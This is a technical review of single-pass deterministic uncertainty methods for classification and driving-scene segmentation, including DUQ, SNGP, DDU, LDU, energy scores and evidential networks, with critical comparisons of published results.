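Deterministic methods make only one prediction per image, so they can't measure disagreement between ensemble members. The simplest use the softmax probability, while others use the features that the backbone passes to the head. In the training data, the features of road pixels cluster in one region of feature space and those of car pixels in another. If a new pixel's features lie far from every cluster, the pixel probably shows something unfamiliar, even if the head labels it as road with 99% probability.

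Developers can describe the clusters by their centres and use the distance to the nearest centre as a measure of uncertainty. They can also fit a probability density to the training features and treat low density as high uncertainty. Computing either score adds only a little work to an ordinary forward pass.

### Feature collapse

These scores fail if the backbone gives an unknown object the same features as a known class. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. It can happen because ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so a network can discard any information that does not help predict them.

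Their example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a label that depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it is as confident for the input (1, 1000) as for (1, 0), although no training example was close to (1, 1000). The training data cannot determine whether this confidence is a mistake, because that depends on what $x_2$ means. In medical data, an extreme value should probably be flagged, but if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it.

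Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained two small networks on "two moons", a toy problem with two interleaved crescents of points. Both were about 99% accurate, but only one kept the features of the two classes well apart. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows the consequence on the same problem. When a distance-based output layer was added to a plain fully connected network, the estimated uncertainty stayed low even far from the training points, whereas it rose there with a residual network under the constraint described next.

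### The bi-Lipschitz condition

Most methods in this group try to prevent collapse by tying distances between features to distances between images. Let $h$ be the backbone and $x_1$ and $x_2$ any two images. The bi-Lipschitz condition is

$$L_1\,\|x_1-x_2\|\;\le\;\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|\;\le\;L_2\,\|x_1-x_2\|,\qquad 0<L_1<1<L_2$$

The lower bound prevents feature collapse by forcing different images to have different features. The upper bound prevents oversensitivity, in which a little sensor noise could move a familiar road pixel far from the road cluster. The upper bound alone does not prevent collapse, since a network that maps every image to the same point satisfies it for any $L_2$.

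Developers enforce the condition in two main ways. A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that keeps the network's response to small input changes near a chosen size. Spectral normalisation instead rescales each weight matrix during training so that its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any input, stays below a limit $c$. This provides only the upper bound. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If $g$ shrinks all distances by at least a factor $\alpha<1$, the triangle inequality gives

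$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x_1-x_2\|\;\le\;\|x_1+g(x_1)-x_2-g(x_2)\|\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

The bounds multiply from block to block. With $\alpha=0.5$ and 16 blocks, the guaranteed minimum is $0.5^{16}$, or 0.000015 of the original distance, so the condition rules out complete collapse but still lets distances shrink almost to zero. The argument also doesn't cover the layers of a ResNet that reduce resolution, because they don't add an unchanged copy of their input to their output.

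A more basic difficulty is that the usual straight-line distance between pixel values may not be meaningful for images, as Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) suspect in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. In a photograph of a million pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 1, brightening every value by 0.05 moves the image by a distance of 87. An unknown object that covers 1,000 pixels and changes their values by 0.5 moves it by only 27. The lower bound therefore guarantees a larger response to the change of light than to the object.

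### Distance to class centres: DUQ

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax with one centre, or centroid, per class. A class-specific matrix $W_c$ maps the features to a vector of $n$ numbers, and the score of class $c$ depends on the distance from that vector to the centroid $e_c$:

$$K_c=\exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac1n\,\|W_c\,h(x)-e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

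The predicted label is the class with the highest $K_c$, and a low maximum score means high uncertainty. The length scale $\sigma$ sets how fast the score falls as the mean squared difference grows. With $\sigma=0.1$, a difference of 0.01 gives a score of 0.61, and a difference of 0.05 gives 0.08. The scores do not have to sum to one, so all of them can be close to zero at once, which a softmax does not allow.

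During training, each class has its own yes-or-no loss, and each centroid follows a slow moving average of the vectors from its class. The gradient penalty is

$$\lambda\left[\Bigl\|\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\Bigr\|^2-1\right]^2$$

The penalty is two-sided, so it also increases the network's sensitivity when it is too low. Van Amersfoort and colleagues concede that their explanation of why it works is speculative. The penalty controls the response in only one direction at each point, so the network could still fail to respond to changes in all other directions.

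The DUQ experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With the penalty, DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.906 for a single softmax network and 0.933 for an ensemble of five. Without it, DUQ reached only 0.861, so distance to a centroid was a worse signal than softmax entropy. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and raised the training time per epoch from 27 to 103 seconds on a GTX 1080 Ti. Developers also can't choose its weight $\lambda$ by accuracy, because a weight of zero tends to give the best accuracy.

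DUQ has not scaled well. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. Spectral normalisation and careful tuning made training possible, but the results remained erratic. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, DUQ's AUROC was 88.7% with a spread of 6.3 points, while the density method DDU, described below, reached 89.6% with a spread of 1.6 points.

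Postels and colleagues could not train DUQ on CIFAR-100 or on segmentation. They attribute this to the centroids, which become noisy when there are many classes with few examples each. The penalty weight they list for DUQ on CIFAR-10 is zero, because they chose settings by validation loss. Their DUQ results are therefore for a version without the penalty that van Amersfoort and colleagues found essential.

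*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's penalty with a backbone that satisfies both bounds by construction. This could remove one source of instability, but the noisy centroids would remain.

### A Gaussian-process output layer: SNGP

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which applies spectral normalisation to a network's hidden layers and replaces its output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its predictions have little variance near the training data and return to a broad prior away from them.

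An exact Gaussian process compares each new input with every training example, which would take far too long. SNGP approximates it with a layer of fixed random weights $W$ and offsets $b$. The layer turns the features $h$ into $\phi(h)=\cos(-Wh+b)$, and training adjusts only the weights $\beta$ that turn $\phi$ into class scores. The variance of a score is then

$$v(h)=\phi(h)^\top\,\Sigma\,\phi(h)$$

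During training, the software accumulates the inverse of $\Sigma$ from the training features. The variance becomes small in directions that these features occupy and stays large elsewhere. According to the extended version of the method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the variance grows in proportion to the distance from the training data in feature space.

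Developers can then adjust the class probabilities for the variance $v$ by dividing the scores by $\sqrt{1+\kappa v}$, where $\kappa$ is a constant. Suppose two classes have scores of 4 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 0.98. If $\kappa v=15$, the scores become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. Unlike a distance to a centroid, this uncertainty depends both on how familiar the features are and on how clearly they favour one class.

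The combination can give an ambiguous but familiar pixel the same flattened probabilities as an unfamiliar one. DUQ has a similar problem, because features halfway between two centroids are far from both and look like those of an unknown object.

### One Gaussian per class: DDU

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether these special output layers were necessary. Their method, DDU, keeps the ordinary softmax and fits the density afterwards:

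1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation and the usual loss.
2. Run the training images through it once and record their features $z$.
3. For each class $c$, compute the mean and covariance matrix of its features, which define a Gaussian distribution $p(z\mid c)$.
4. For a new input, compute the density $p(z)=\sum_c p(z\mid c)\,p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data.

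Low feature density indicates epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy indicates aleatoric uncertainty, so the two scores together can separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and pictures of clothing as unfamiliar images. Softmax entropy was high for the ambiguous digits but took almost any value for clothing. Feature density separated clothing from digits in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, but not in two older networks without residual connections, whose features had collapsed.

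DDU remains in use. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, implements both DDU and DUQ and describes DDU's features as only "approximately bi-Lipschitz".

How well DDU works depends heavily on who trains it. Three studies trained it on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

| Study | Accuracy of DDU network, % | AUROC, DDU | AUROC, SNGP | AUROC, deep ensemble |
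|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) | 96.0 | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.977 |
| Franchi and colleagues (2022) | 87.9 | 0.820 | 0.845 | 0.851 |
| Postels and colleagues (2021) | 88.4 | 0.663 | 0.925 | 0.937 |

DDU matched the ensemble only in the study by its inventors, who used a large Wide-ResNet-28-10. The other two studies used ordinary ResNets that were about eight points less accurate. The quality of the features limits the density estimate, so weaker features may explain much of the gap between DDU and the ensemble in those studies. They do not explain why SNGP performed so much better than DDU in the study by Postels and colleagues.

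### What changes when every pixel needs a score

A segmentation network needs a density estimate for every location, rather than one per image as in classification. The simplest extension, fitting separate Gaussians at each location, would take an impractical amount of memory. With 256 features per location, a covariance matrix has 65,536 entries, so 21 classes need about 1.4 million. Separate matrices for each location on a 128 × 128 grid would need 22.5 billion entries. They would also be hard to estimate, because an invertible covariance matrix requires at least 257 examples of the class at that exact location, and few classes appear that often at every location.

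Each feature vector summarises a patch of the image, so the vectors of neighbouring pixels share much of their information. An unknown object can therefore change the features of the familiar pixels around it, and a small object may barely change the features at its own pixels because the surrounding road dominates them. Backbones also compute features on a coarser grid than the image, so the method must upsample the uncertainty map, which blurs it further.

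Class boundaries are another likely source of false alarms. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 0 for road and 10 for pavement, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A pixel on the kerb might have a value of 5, which is five standard deviations from either class. An unknown object with a value of −5 is just as far from the nearest class, so its density is about the same, and density alone cannot distinguish it from the kerb pixel.

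The bi-Lipschitz condition also gives weaker protection in segmentation. It applies to the whole image and the whole feature map, so when an unknown object appears, the network can satisfy the lower bound by changing features away from the object.

### DDU on Pascal VOC

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) used one mean and one covariance matrix per class across all locations, instead of a separate Gaussian for each location. To justify this, they compared average features at pairs of distant pixels in Pascal VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. The averages for the same class were much closer together than those for different classes, wherever the pixels were. This is plausible because the final layer applies the same weights at every location, so each class's features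 must have a similar meaning everywhere.

The DDU experiments used a DeepLabv3+ network with a ResNet-101 backbone. DDU and the softmax network both had an mIoU of 78.53%. Five dropout passes gave 78.61%, and an ensemble of three gave 78.47%. The uncertainty tests measured how often confident pixels were right, how often wrong pixels were uncertain, and the share of pixels that were either right and confident or wrong and uncertain. DDU did best on all three over most thresholds, but the paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

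In one example image, the network mislabelled a large patch. Feature density was low over the whole patch, as intended, while softmax entropy was high only along its edges. But the study included no objects from outside the training classes, and its baselines used only three ensemble members and five dropout passes.

It is also unclear whether the network was trained under a bi-Lipschitz constraint. The description of its training does not mention spectral normalisation, and its mIoU matches the softmax network's to two decimal places, as it would if both scores came from the same unconstrained network. The results may therefore show that densities help rank errors without the constraint, and provide little evidence of how the constraint affects segmentation.

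The term $p(c)$ in the density can also matter. If one class has a hundredth as many training pixels as another, the log-density of its typical pixels is lower by $\log 100=4.6$, other things being equal. The method could then assign too much uncertainty to a rare but familiar class, such as bicycles.

### What the constraint costs in accuracy

In 2022, Franchi and colleagues measured how a Lipschitz constraint affects segmentation. They trained DeepLabv3+ networks with a ResNet-50 backbone on Cityscapes and on MUAD, a synthetic driving dataset, with and without the constraint.

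| Test images | mIoU, ordinary training, % | mIoU, Lipschitz training, % |
|---|---|---|
| MUAD, normal conditions | 68.90 | 53.96 |
| MUAD, severe weather and unknown objects | 18.94 | 7.8 |
| Cityscapes | 76.84 | 58.38 |
| Cityscapes, mildest corruption | 51.59 | 44.70 |
| Cityscapes, strongest corruption | 24.84 | 18.36 |

A loss of 15 to 18 points on clean images would rule out the method for most vehicles. On CIFAR-10, the same constraint raised accuracy slightly, from 88.0% to 88.5%, so the problem did not show up on small classification tasks. Segmentation accuracy may fall because the network has to magnify small differences, such as those between road and pavement of the same colour, and the upper bound limits how far it can do so.

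The constraint did not improve detection on the MUAD images with unknown objects either, where it lowered the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 0.862 to 0.842. This comparison is only partly fair, because the constraint is meant to help scores based on distance or density, and Franchi and colleagues did not test it with such a score on MUAD. Their table includes MIR, a density method that needs no Lipschitz constraint, but MIR's mIoU and ECE are identical to those of the Lipschitz network on all four MUAD test sets. Either both rows come from the same network or one contains an error, so MIR's poor results there are weak evidence against it.

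The results of Postels and colleagues appear to contradict this loss of accuracy. Their dilated ResNet, trained on Cityscapes, reached an mIoU of 51.9% with SNGP and 50.5% with DDU, both with spectral normalisation, compared with 50.3% for the ordinary network. A looser constraint probably explains much of the difference. For SNGP, they set the limit $c$ to 6, so a layer could stretch distances up to sixfold. The residual argument needs a factor below 1, so it no longer guaranteed a lower bound. The work on invertible residual networks that Franchi and colleagues cite for their version does require a factor below 1. The ordinary network of Postels and colleagues was also far less accurate, so it had less accuracy to lose. Developers can apparently keep their accuracy by loosening the constraint, but they then lose the guarantee against feature collapse.

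### Ranking errors when conditions change

Postels and colleagues mainly tested whether these scores still indicate errors when the scene changes. They call this calibration, but most of the scores are not probabilities, so ECE does not apply, and they measured the AUROC for separating wrongly labelled pixels from correct ones instead. One test used Cityscapes images with artificial noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five strengths. The other used CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained the networks on midday scenes, then tested them as the sun sank below the horizon and as rain increased.

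All networks were dilated ResNets, and the ensemble and dropout methods used mutual information as their uncertainty score. MIR, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier, requires a second decoder to be able to reconstruct the image from the features, and fits a density to those features. This requirement discourages the network from discarding information, but does not impose a distance.

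| Method | Error AUROC, corrupted Cityscapes | Error AUROC, CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 |

On the CARLA images, DDU did slightly worse than guessing. The two density methods were also well below softmax entropy in both tests. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only deterministic method to beat softmax entropy consistently, but their figures support this only for Cityscapes, since SNGP was marginally below softmax entropy on CARLA.

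They attribute this to features containing much information unrelated to whether a label is right. At dusk, for example, the features of every road pixel move away from those seen at midday, so the density falls across the whole road, although the network may still label most of it correctly. SNGP is less affected because its uncertainty also depends on how clearly the scores favour one class. Postels and colleagues add that a density fitted to one network leaves out uncertainty about that network's weights, which ensembles and dropout try to capture.

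Defenders of density methods can answer that finding errors and finding unknown objects are different tasks, and Postels and colleagues accept that such methods can detect unfamiliar data well. This defence is weaker for a moving car than for a collection of photographs, because if the density drops everywhere at dusk, a threshold chosen at midday will flag the road as well as the object lying on it.

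Postels and colleagues also questioned whether the constraint works as intended. They varied its strength in small networks trained on handwritten digits and tested them on rotated digits. Stronger regularisation clearly improved the ranking of errors only for MIR. For DUQ, the ranking tended to worsen as the penalty increased (correlation −0.83).

### Prototypes and an error-predicting head: LDU

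Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty (LDU), the method that Franchi and colleagues propose, responds to both problems. It drops the Lipschitz constraint and trains part of the network to predict errors directly. The backbone computes features $z$ as usual. A new layer then compares them with $m$ learned reference vectors, or prototypes, $p_1,\dots,p_m$, using cosine similarity:

$$s_i=\frac{z\cdot p_i}{\|z\|\,\|p_i\|},\qquad u_i=\exp(-s_i)$$

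The similarity lies between −1 and 1. Franchi and colleagues chose it because an unbounded distance could make training unstable. The similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors and ignores the length of $z$, so a faint pattern and a strong one in the same direction get the same value. The prototypes do not represent particular classes, and their number can be chosen freely; the street-scene networks had 22 or 30.

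Two heads use the values $u_i$. One predicts the class, and the other, a small network with one hidden layer, predicts the error. Training adds three losses to the ordinary one, all multiplied by a common weight:

- A dissimilarity loss, $-\sum_{i<j}\|p_i-p_j\|$, keeps the prototypes from merging into one.
- An entropy loss encourages each input to resemble several prototypes instead of just one.
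- An uncertainty loss trains the second head to match the classification loss, rescaled so that the smallest value in each training batch is 0 and the largest is 1.

The rescaling makes the target relative to the batch, so the hardest pixel in a batch of easy images still has a target of 1, even if the network labels it correctly.

On CIFAR-10 with house numbers, the uncertainty loss alone gave an AUROC of 0.820, and all three losses together gave 0.872. Franchi and colleagues report that detection improves with more prototypes, although 16 prototypes (0.848) did better than 32 (0.813).

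LDU avoided the loss of accuracy. Its mIoU was 69.32% on MUAD and 76.62% on Cityscapes, close to the ordinary networks' scores and about 15 and 18 points above those of the constrained networks. On Cityscapes, it lowered ECE from 0.118 to 0.089, compared with 0.114 for an ensemble.

Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that without the constraint they cannot guarantee that known and unknown objects have different features. They also argue that a small Lipschitz constant can itself cause collapse. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ and its input $X$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

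$$P\bigl(|f(X)-\mathbb E f(X)|>t\bigr)\;\le\;2\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2K^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma=1$, $t=0.5$ and $K=0.1$, the bound is about 0.000007, so nearly all outputs lie close together. This is a fair objection to the upper bound on its own, but it is less convincing against density methods, because a Gaussian fitted to shrunken features shrinks with them. If every distance falls by the same factor, an unknown object stays the same number of standard deviations from the known classes.

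A more serious doubt concerns the error-predicting head, which learns only from mistakes on familiar classes and has no examples of unknown objects in its training. As expected, Franchi and colleagues found that on the two-moons dataset the head was uncertain between the two classes but not away from the data. After a second round of training with artificial outliers, it was uncertain around the data instead. They did not use this second round for street scenes, where they say they did not encounter the problem. LDU's detection scores on those scenes were close to an ensemble's or better, but it is unclear from its design why the head should respond to unknown objects.

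*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) presents a later method that also compares features with learned prototypes and works with any type of backbone. Its tests cover synthetic data, image classification and text. The paper lists the lack of a deep theoretical understanding of feature collapse as a limitation and leaves large vision tasks to future work.

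### Information shared between decoder layers: RADMI

Stevens, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2026), in *RADMI*, avoid both the constraint and the comparison with training features. Their method works on an existing segmentation network with a decoder, the series of layers that restores features to the resolution of the image. It measures how strongly the features of two consecutive decoder layers depend on each other:

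1. Bring the two feature maps to the same resolution.
2. Take a small patch around each location and treat its positions as samples.
3. Estimate the covariance matrices $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$ of the two layers within the patch, and the matrix $\Sigma$ of both layers together.
4. Assuming Gaussian features, compute their mutual information, $I=\tfrac12\log\dfrac{|\Sigma_a|\,|\Sigma_b|}{|\Sigma|}$.
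5. Repeat this for each pair of consecutive layers, enlarge the maps, and average them with more weight on the finer ones.

This mutual information is between two layers of one network, whereas the ensemble quantity of the same name measures disagreement between members. Stevens and colleagues expect the mutual information between layers to be high where the decoder has to combine conflicting information, especially at class boundaries, and low inside uniform regions.

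RADMI was tested on seismic images of rock layers under the North Sea, with a small U-Net and six classes. The reference was the predictive entropy of an ensemble of 30 networks. RADMI's map had a correlation of 0.674 with the ensemble's, compared with 0.639 for 20 dropout passes and 0.605 for softmax entropy. The differences were larger in rank correlation, which was 0.559 for RADMI, 0.273 for dropout and 0.230 for softmax entropy. The correlation with the network's actual errors was 0.543 for RADMI, 0.493 for softmax entropy and 0.715 for the ensemble.

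These results answer one objection to density scores, because RADMI tracked errors better than softmax entropy on test sections that differed somewhat from the training data. But predictive entropy includes aleatoric uncertainty, so marking ambiguous boundaries also improves a method's agreement with the ensemble. The study did not test unknown objects or compare RADMI with DDU or LDU. A uniform grey mattress on a road could be a difficult case for RADMI, which would probably mark the mattress's outline, as it does for familiar objects, and assign low uncertainty to the inside.

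## Uncertainty read from the network's outputs

Some deterministic methods use only the logits, the class scores that the last layer produces before the softmax. The simplest of these work on an existing network without retraining. Others change the output layer or the whole network so that a pixel can receive little support for any class.

### The maximum logit and the energy score

Maximum softmax probability works poorly when many classes look alike. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, observed that a classifier with hundreds of classes may spread its probability over several similar ones, so even a familiar object gets a low confidence. They proposed using the highest logit instead. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, the anomaly score is

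$$-\max_k z_k$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which combines the logits of all $K$ classes:

$$E=-T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(\frac{z_k}{T}\right)$$

High energy indicates an unfamiliar input. At the usual temperature of $T = 1$, the energy is at most $\log K$ below the negative of the highest logit. For the 19 classes of Cityscapes, $\log K$ is about 2.94.

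At $T=1$, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals $\max_k z_k+E$, so the absolute size of the logits cancels out of softmax confidence but remains in the energy. The following example has three classes.

| Pixel | Logits | Top softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | (12, 7, 5) | 0.992 | 12 | −12.01 |
| Unknown object | (5, 0, −2) | 0.992 | 5 | −5.01 |
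| Kerb | (8, 8, 1) | 0.500 | 8 | −8.69 |

Softmax gives the road and the unknown object the same confidence, and the kerb the lowest. An energy threshold of −7 would flag only the unknown object. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

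In 2020 tests with a WideResNet and six sets of unfamiliar images, each threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar images. Softmax confidence accepted 51.0% of the unfamiliar images, and energy accepted 33.0%. Energy raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%, but lowered it for pictures of textures (from 88.5% to 85.2%) and house numbers (from 91.9% to 91.0%).

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues tested the maximum logit on street scenes, using a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone. They also tested a dropout score, the variance of the class probabilities between passes.

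| Score | StreetHazards FPR95 | StreetHazards AUPR | BDD-Anomaly FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 33.7 | 6.6 | 24.5 | 3.7 |
| Probability of the background class | 69.0 | 4.5 | 40.1 | 1.1 |
| Dropout variance | 79.4 | 7.5 | 16.6 | 4.3 |
| Maximum logit | 26.5 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 5.4 |

The maximum logit did best on both datasets and needed only one forward pass. It still produced false alarms along object outlines, but fewer than softmax confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this is because the highest logit stays about the same when one class replaces another at a boundary, as at the kerb in the example.

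They calculated each measure separately for every image and then averaged the results, so the averages do not show whether a single threshold would work for a whole drive. The advantage also depends on the measure. In the later StreetHazards tests by Galesso and colleagues, the highest logit beat entropy on AUPR but not on FPR95.

### Why a large logit need not mean a familiar object

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training data, so energy should be lower for more common inputs. But the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it does not determine the absolute level of the logits, and it is computed without any unfamiliar objects.

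The scores work mainly because of a regularity that researchers have observed in trained networks. According to *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), inputs from unknown classes tend to produce weaker features. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features $h_j$ plus a constant,

$$z_k=\sum_j w_{k,j}\,h_j+b_k$$

so weaker features usually mean smaller logits.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that logit scores detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. This would explain why such scores miss inputs with unexpected features, a failure described in *COSTARR* (2025). If a feature has a weight near zero for every class, even a very strong response leaves the logits almost unchanged. A carnival float with wheels, windows and painted metal could therefore get as high a car logit as a real car, whatever other features it has. A density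 fitted to the features might still detect the difference.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows mathematically that a network can be highly confident about inputs very unlike its training data. The result applies to networks built from linear layers and the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region, where the logits are $\alpha Vx+a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. The gaps between the logits then grow with $\alpha$, and for almost every $x$ the softmax confidence approaches 1.

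Whether the energy rises or falls depends on the signs of the entries in $Vx$. Take two classes, $\alpha=10$ and $a=0$. If $Vx=(2,1)$, the logits are 20 and 10, and the energy is −20, so the input looks extremely familiar. If $Vx=(-1,-2)$, the logits are −10 and −20, and the energy is +10, so a threshold would flag the input. The softmax confidence is 0.99995 in both cases. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have an upper limit.

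Logits also differ systematically between classes. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get larger logits even when the evidence for the input is no stronger, and subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. An earlier correction for street scenes, the standardized maximum logit, uses the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the highest logit among training pixels with the predicted class $c$:

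$$\frac{\max_k z_k-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Suppose the mean logit is 14 for road and 8 for traffic signs, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. An object labelled as road with a logit of 9 is then 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for its class, while a sign with a logit of 8 is typical. The uncorrected score would still rank the sign as more anomalous because its logit is lower. *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021) says this correction brings a large improvement but cannot distinguish difficult pixels of familiar classes from anomalies.

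Recent results for image classifiers are similarly mixed. With a DenseNet-121, *GHOST* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for both the maximum logit and energy on one set of unknown images, against 0.84 for softmax confidence. On a set chosen to be hard, the maximum logit scored 0.70 and energy 0.69, slightly below softmax confidence at 0.71.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network produces a non-negative number $e_k$ for each class, the evidence for that class, instead of softmax probabilities. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters $\alpha_k=e_k+1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. One forward pass thus describes a range of predictions, much as the members of an ensemble do. The parameters give the average probabilities $\bar p_k$ and the uncertainty $u$, also called vacuity:

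$$\alpha_0=\sum_k\alpha_k=K+\sum_k e_k,\qquad \bar p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0},\qquad u=\frac{K}{\alpha_0}$$

With no evidence, $u$ is 1 and the classes are equally probable. As the total evidence grows, $u$ approaches zero. The table shows three pixels for a network with three classes.

| Case | Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | Average probabilities | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much evidence for one class | (27, 3, 0) | (28, 4, 1) | (0.85, 0.12, 0.03) | 0.09 |
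| Little evidence | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (1.9, 1.1, 1) | (0.48, 0.28, 0.25) | 0.75 |
| Much evidence for two classes | (15, 15, 0) | (16, 16, 1) | (0.48, 0.48, 0.03) | 0.09 |

The evidence for each of the first two pixels is split 90% to 10%, but the first has thirty times as much of it. The standard deviation of the top probability is therefore 0.06 for the first pixel and 0.22 for the second. The third pixel, which could lie on a kerb, has a low $u$ because the network found plenty of evidence, but its average probabilities would have high entropy because that evidence is divided. As in DDU, the two scores together can in principle separate ambiguous pixels from unfamiliar ones.

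### Nothing in ordinary training fixes the evidence

This interpretation holds only if the network produces little evidence for unfamiliar objects, which ordinary training does not ensure. One common loss for a pixel with the correct class $y$ is $\log\alpha_0-\log\alpha_y$, which depends only on the ratio of $\alpha_0$ to $\alpha_y$. This loss therefore does not fully determine the total evidence, even on familiar pixels. For example, the parameters (28, 4, 1) and (56, 8, 2) have the same loss, although $u$ is 0.09 for the first and 0.045 for the second.

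Another common loss averages the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution. For the same average probabilities, this loss is always lower when the total evidence is larger, so training with it favors evidence that grows without limit. Neither loss contains a term for objects outside the training classes, so two networks could fit the training images equally well but assign very different amounts of evidence to a mattress on the road. Feature collapse can also raise the evidence for an unknown object.

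One remedy is a regularisation term, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that pulls the evidence for wrong classes towards zero, in the hope that low evidence becomes the default. Other methods derive the evidence from feature densities, but this brings back the difficulties of those densities. A more direct remedy is to train on proxy unknowns, which are examples of objects outside the known classes, and penalise any evidence the network assigns to them.

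Training on proxies fixes the output only for inputs that resemble the known data or the proxies. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves a related result for networks trained to have an energy below $m_{\text{in}}$ on known data and above $m_{\text{out}}$ on proxies. If $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ is the probability that an input comes from the known data and not from the proxies, the ideal energy is

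$$E^*(x)=m_{\text{out}}-p(\text{in}\mid x)\,(m_{\text{out}}-m_{\text{in}})$$

This is equivalent to an ordinary classifier that separates known data from proxies. For an object unlike either, the result depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### Two LiDAR studies

Mohan, Hindel and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, tested evidential outputs with and without proxies. Their network, ULOPS, labels laser scans and separates individual objects. It treats a location as unknown if its uncertainty is at least three standard deviations above the mean. The paper prints the uncertainty formula upside down, as $\alpha_0/K$, but its description makes clear that less evidence should mean more uncertainty.

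The researchers trained on SemanticKITTI and tested on KITTI-360, recorded with the same sensors in other districts of the same city. Three penalties use training points labelled as unknown. The first pushes their Dirichlet parameters towards 1, the second raises their average uncertainty above that of known points, and the third compares individual pairs of known and unknown points. The table shows "unknown quality", a percentage that reflects both how many unknown objects the network finds and how well it outlines them. The middle column excludes object types that also served as proxies.

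| Method | Unknown quality, new kinds only | Unknown quality, all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| DUQ | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| SNGP | 14.6 | 22.8 |
| Dirichlet outputs, no proxies | 27.9 | 31.2 |
| With the first penalty | 31.7 | 34.5 |
| With the first two penalties | 32.3 | 35.1 |
| With all three penalties | 35.3 | 38.6 |

Dirichlet outputs did much better than softmax even without proxies, so they were still useful without a guarantee. The penalties added 7.4 points in both columns, which suggests that what the network learned from the proxies carried over to new kinds of object. The test cannot show whether it would carry over to another city or sensor. The comparison also uses a single threshold rule instead of AUROC or AUPR, so softmax may have scored very low partly because the rule suits it badly.

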